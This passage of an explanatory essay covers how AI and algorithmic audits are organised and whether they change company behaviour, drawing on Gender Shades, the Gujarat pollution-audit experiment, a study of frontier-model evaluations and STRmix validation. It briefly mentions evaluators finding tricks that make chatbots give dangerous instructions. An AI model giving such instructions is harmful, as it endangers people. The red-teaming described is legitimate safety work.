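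Accreditation means that a recognised body checks an auditor's competence and impartiality before the auditor can work. *Who Audits the Auditors?* raised the idea for AI in 2022, and Desai supports it "where appropriate", along with disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of each assessor's work. But accreditation requires agreement on what makes a good audit. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading AI companies' industry body, reported that few organisations could rigorously assess frontier models and that there were no technical standards for testing the models' capabilities. Strict entry rules could leave only a handful of large firms, while loose ones would give weak auditors official approval.

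A body that audits the auditors would keep checking them after they are accredited. The United States created one for financial auditing in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects and can punish the firms that audit listed companies, and a levy on companies and brokers funds it. Manheim and colleagues want a standards board for AI audits that would also keep the methods up to date. Repeating a sample of audits raises the chance of catching a false pass. If that chance rose from 5% to 25%, an exposure cost of only $8 million would be enough to make honesty more profitable for the firm in the example.

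Under pooled payment, companies pay into a common fund and somebody else assigns the auditors, so companies no longer choose or directly pay their own. The best evidence that this can help comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

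For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they added a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect came from the pooled payment. It is also easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to recheck a judgement about an AI company's safety culture. Still, the experiment was a randomised test of the same conflict of interest that AI auditors face.

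Public payment goes a step further, but it makes auditors depend on a government's budget and priorities.

### Protection for uncontracted auditors

Auditors without a contract avoid the conflict of interest that fees create, but the company may sue them or block their access. Websites and AI services often forbid the methods an audit needs, such as creating fake accounts or sending thousands of automated queries.

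In the United States, researchers long feared that breaking such terms could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Wilson and Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, were among those who challenged the law in court, because they wanted to test hiring websites with invented job seekers. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this is less help to people looking for bias rather than security flaws.

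Neither step stops a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules on reporting flaws. It also asks them to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts, with independent reviewers helping to separate real research from misuse. The second promise is harder to keep, because a researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison looks just like someone who wants to make one. Both promises also depend on the company's willingness to honour them, so many researchers would prefer a law.

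The EU has gone further for platforms by giving qualifying researchers a right to publicly accessible data, and in some cases to internal data, under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access. The right covers research into the risks that large platforms create, so someone who wants to test a hiring tool can't rely on it.

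### Who should do the auditing?

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, surveys the rival designs in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). They include private firms that certify systems, a single independent body, government approval before release, and evaluators inside companies. The group warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". In a companion piece, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but adds that people still struggle to build tests that measure what they intend, a problem that no choice of institution solves.

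Supporters of private auditors, such as Desai and the Transparency Coalition, point to accounting and security, where an established profession already does similar work. Private firms can grow with demand, and a developer that dislikes one firm's methods can choose another. The main objection is that this choice may lead firms to compete by being lenient. Another, which Desai concedes, is that an expensive process could exclude smaller developers.

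Government testers don't depend on the developer for fees, and they can use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. Such a snapshot may reveal little about how the company is run. Governments also have their own interests, since they buy AI and want their national companies to succeed. The current American administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, an approach the vice president has praised, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

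The signatories of the accord plan to meet regularly to set safety standards, in effect forming an informal industry standards body. Their engineers understand the technology better than almost anyone, and the signatories can revise a standard much faster than a legislature can amend a law. But they would write the criteria for their own audits, and each has a commercial reason to keep those criteria cheap to meet. An industry body would be more convincing if outsiders had votes on it and somebody else chose the auditors.

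Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for embedded evaluators in a September essay, which SE Gyges quotes. The evaluators would check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic gains credibility from the idea, and the organisations that want the work, including Apollo and Accenture, gain access or income. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face is itself in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation.

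Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors work for a public authority, though, and a bank cannot remove them for findings it dislikes. Anthropic and OpenAI host evaluators on site, but those evaluators lack the supervisors' legal power, which only a legislature could grant.

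## Do audits change what companies do?

Some audits have led companies to fix products, and a few have led them to withdraw one. In the best-documented cases, the auditors named the company and publicised the fault, and often someone with legal power pursued it. For most serious findings about the leading AI models, though, there is no public record of a specific response.

### From a finding to a change

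An audit can lead to change in several ways:

- The company corrects the fault privately after hearing from the auditor, as the maker of the health-care algorithm began to do.
- Publicity embarrasses the company, or gives an advantage to a rival without the fault.
- Customers stop buying the product.
- People harmed by the system sue and use the audit as evidence.
- A regulator or legislature imposes a fine, a condition or a new rule.
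- The owner withdraws the system, as LAION did with LAION-5B.

Kun argues that accountability requires a sanction, and that its purpose is to get a better system in future. Customers can sometimes impose the sanction. Makers of networking equipment submit their products to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices. Kun thinks neither customers nor the law yet put enough pressure on AI companies to have this effect reliably. Customer pressure is especially weak for hiring tools because the people a biased tool rejects are not the ones who buy it.

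### Evidence that the audit was the cause

A company that improves its product after an audit might have done so anyway. The audit is a more likely cause if the change came soon afterwards, if it fixed the particular fault the auditor found, and if the company's statements or internal records mention the audit. It also helps to compare the company with similar ones that nobody audited:

estimated effect = change in audited companies − change in unaudited companies

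Suppose audited companies cut their error rate from 10% to 4%, while unaudited ones went from 10% to 7% because the technology improved. The estimated effect of the audit is 3 percentage points, although the audited companies improved by 6.

Comparing audited companies with others is fair only if both groups would have changed at the same rate without the audit. Random assignment is the best way to ensure that. In the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits, the plants with randomly assigned, independently paid auditors reduced their emissions. AI auditors usually choose companies where they suspect a problem, so the audited companies differ from the others from the start.

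Before-and-after studies can also miss an effect, because a company that expects an audit may fix its product before anyone finds the fault.

### Face-analysis products, 2017 to 2018

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Their project, Gender Shades, compared error rates by sex and skin tone, using photographs with similar numbers of darker and lighter faces. In December they sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, without saying which results belonged to which company. They published the companies' names in February 2018, and the New York Times covered the story.

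In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups. In 2018, all five products made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men.

| Product | In the first audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) |
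|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 6.6% | Unknown | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 8.7% | Unknown | 31.4 |

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their improvement is unknown and the formula above cannot be applied. The table shows that the named companies had better products in August 2018, but not that they had improved more than the others. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this limitation. They picked Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first audit and Amazon because police were using its software, so the two extra companies were also not a random sample.

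The companies' own behaviour is better evidence that the audit had an effect. IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. The error rate for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The audit very probably influenced the updates at IBM and Microsoft, since both companies mentioned it in their announcements. IBM may already have been working on its update, however, because 66 days is a short time to retrain and release a product. The evidence that the audit influenced Face++ is mainly the timing.

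The improvement was also more limited than it appeared. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of test, because the published study explained how to recreate it.

Fixing one task also did not fix the others. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on tasks that included judging whether two pictures show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. IBM's attempt to get more varied training data created a privacy problem, because the people who owned the photographs it used from the website Flickr had not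 agreed to their use in face recognition.

The audit's influence on policy is harder to isolate. Campaigners and politicians cited it when they called for limits on face recognition, and cities including San Francisco restricted the technology. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling it to the police, at least for a time. These announcements came during large protests over racial justice, which were probably the more immediate cause.

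Publicity also doesn't always change what companies do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers an institute that publicly grades nine AI companies on safety. Four of them (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer its survey. The companies might have retreated further from their safety pledges without the grades, but bad grades haven't made all of them cooperate. A broad grade is easier to ignore than a specific error rate that a rival has already reduced.

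### Which kinds of audit had consequences?

Birhane and colleagues looked for the consequences of 341 academic audits from conferences held between 2018 and 2022. They also examined selected work by journalists, campaign groups, government bodies, consultancies and law firms.

| Auditor | Consequences they found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | Action by regulators, lawsuits, changes to systems | A settlement with the US Justice Department made Facebook stop using one of its tools for targeting housing adverts |
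| Campaign groups | Court victories, suspensions and bans | The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for disabled people in Idaho |
| Law firms | Revised or abandoned systems, when they acted for the people affected | The British government dropped algorithms for grading school-leavers and sorting visa applications |
| Government bodies | Fines and standards | Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million over its use of children's data |
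| Consultancies | Mostly unclear | HireVue said it would stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after campaigners complained to the Federal Trade Commission |
| Academics | Often unclear, with some press coverage and occasional reforms | The makers of an image dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, withdrew it |

Journalists were judged to have had the most impact, with campaign groups also doing well. Academics tended to stop after measuring a problem and publishing a paper, and rarely demanded a particular change. The academic audits with the most visible effects publicly named a company and got the attention of the press, campaigners or regulators.

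This ranking is quite uncertain. For journalism, Birhane and colleagues studied ProPublica and The Markup, two of the field's most prominent outlets, whereas the academic sample included hundreds of ordinary conference papers. A random sample of newspaper investigations might look less impressive. Consultancies and commercial law firms often work in confidence, so they may have prompted changes that outsiders never heard about. The survey also counted press coverage as a form of impact and gave no success rate for any kind of auditor.

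Birhane and colleagues note that audits with consequences tended to have a specific target and make specific demands. ORCAA's audit of HireVue, by contrast, drew criticism for being too general to support any particular allegation or remedy. Birhane and colleagues also credit the successful auditors' efforts to explain their results and press for a response, and their good relationships with the people affected or with someone who could act.

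The timing of an audit and whether the auditor had a contract seemed to matter less. In-house auditors can find a fault early but fail to persuade their managers, and companies can ignore outside auditors. These are patterns in the cases the researchers read, and nobody has tested whether adding a specific demand to an audit makes a company more likely to act.

A company can also meet a specific demand without fixing a larger problem. For example, it can make face recognition equally accurate for everyone and still sell it for mass surveillance. Birhane and colleagues point out that some harms, such as people censoring themselves because they feel watched, may not be suitable for an audit at all.

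### Do AI companies respond to outside evaluations?

The largest study of this question, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, appeared on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on leading AI models between March 2023 and August 2026. They looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded to the reports.

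| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that the researchers could track | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 (14%) |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |

To count as trackable, a finding had to rest on evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This last condition makes the study harder for companies to dismiss, because the researchers did not rely only on their own idea of what is dangerous. The 86% applies to the 179 findings of significant risk, not to all 1,120 findings, most of which were not adverse and trackable.

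A response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. If an evaluator reported that a certain trick made a model give dangerous instructions, a statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count. A new filter that blocked the trick would not count either if the company announced it without mentioning the evaluator's finding.

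Companies may act on a finding without saying so or without crediting the evaluator. They have reasons to keep quiet, since details of a safeguard can help attackers and admitting a fault can create legal trouble. A company may also have found the problem before the evaluator did. Some of the pre-release repairs that Brundage and colleagues mention may never become public. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 102 out of 179, or 57%.

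On the other hand, fixing a known danger is good publicity, so a company's silence is weak evidence that it did not act. The study can't show how often companies acted, and some findings from the summer of 2026 had been public for only a few months when the study appeared. A documented response also doesn't prove that the fix worked.

The objection is much weaker against the narrower conclusion that outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone has dealt with a serious finding. A company that silently repairs a model may make it safer, but the company hasn't explained itself to the public. It may have explained itself privately to a government institute, but these institutes generally can't punish a company for a poor explanation.

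Governments also made little use of the findings. The researchers documented some policy use of 40 of the 211 trackable findings (19%), but only one of these cases involved binding action.

Researchers have compared evaluators of AI with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend borrowing those sectors' formal rules on access, company responses, repairs, checks that the repairs worked, and later follow-up. The EU's Digital Services Act already has some of these rules for large platforms. Such rules need an active regulator, which New York City's hiring law lacked in its first two years.

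### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using an inadequate audit to make a system look accountable or sound. Goodman and Trehu (2022) raised the problem in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, when governments were starting to adopt compulsory audits. Manheim and colleagues propose a standards board partly to prevent it. Auditors can be led into audit-washing because they depend on the company's fees, but it can also happen when everyone follows the rules, if the rules are too loose.

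In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied an example from American crime laboratories. Samples from a crime scene often contain DNA from several people. An analyst estimates how many people contributed, and software then calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means the DNA results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the sample as if an unknown person did. STRmix, one of the two leading programs, had been used in more than 690,000 cases worldwide by March 2025.

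A laboratory has to test such software before using it in real cases. ASB 018, a standard from 2020, sets out what the tests should include. One of its main purposes is to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle, so that laboratories don't use it on the rest.

Jin and colleagues found five test reports in a public repository, all on STRmix. They picked out everything the standard says a laboratory "shall" do, read each requirement as permissively as they could, and concluded that all five reports could pass. They then compared the reports with the standard's aims and found large gaps:

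- Analysts at New York City's laboratory guessed too few contributors for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Such mistakes can distort the result, but two of the other laboratories gave the software the correct number when they tested how well it identified contributors.
- The laboratories often did not say in advance what performance would be acceptable. Maryland's reported false-negative rates of up to 16% and concluded that the software had performed "as expected".
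- To check whether repeated runs gave similar answers, Maryland's laboratory used a single four-person sample. New York's used eight samples.
- One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix".
- None of the five used the errors it had found to rule out any kind of sample. Colorado's advised analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations like those where the software had gone wrong.

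The standard's wording allows all this. It requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of getting the number of contributors wrong, which they can do with very little testing. It also requires "sufficient" studies but doesn't define "sufficient". According to an accompanying factsheet, the tests should set limits on the software's use, but the standard doesn't require laboratories to state any.

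The study shows what the standard permits but is weaker evidence of what usually happens. About 90 American laboratories use STRmix, and five voluntary reports may not represent them. Three of the five were written before the standard existed, and only Maryland's was presented as complying with it. An official inspector might also read the requirements more strictly. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses about this kind of evidence, so they have relevant experience but also a professional stake in the subject. Still, it is a bad sign that the older reports could meet the standard without changes.

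Judges rely on compliance, which can have serious consequences. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with the relevant standards as a reason to let the jury hear the evidence. A judge who takes compliance as a sign of reliability may not look at how the laboratory tested the software.

### Can a weak audit still be useful?

Even a poor audit leaves records and can establish a duty to keep them. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, makes this argument about impact assessments, in which companies examine the possible harms of their own systems. A law requiring them would aim to make companies deal with harms early and to document their decisions and tests for later use. Selbst expects companies to undermine the first aim because they want profits, fear liability and have a lot of discretion over the assessment. The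 second aim can succeed even if they comply only in part. Over time, the requirement might also help make accountability a normal part of the industry's work.

Crime laboratories provide some evidence that testing can set limits that judges can enforce. In *United States v. Ortiz* and *United States v. Johnston*, the courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories' own tests had established. New York City's bias audits were also useful to outsiders. The law required employers to publish the audits, so researchers and the State Comptroller could identify faults in them.

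This defence of weak audits depends on the quality of the records. If a report says only that results were "high" or "close", a later investigator can learn little from it. The fear of liability that makes companies reluctant to fix a problem can also make them reluctant to describe it clearly. And outsiders can't examine a report that stays private, as most laboratories' STRmix reports seem to have done.

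Later scrutiny may also come too late for a defendant who went to prison based on a test discredited five years afterwards. A weak audit is therefore most likely to do good if the auditors publish enough detail for others to check and nobody treats it as proof of safety in the meantime. It may be worse than no audit if a judge, customer or regulator stops asking questions because of it.
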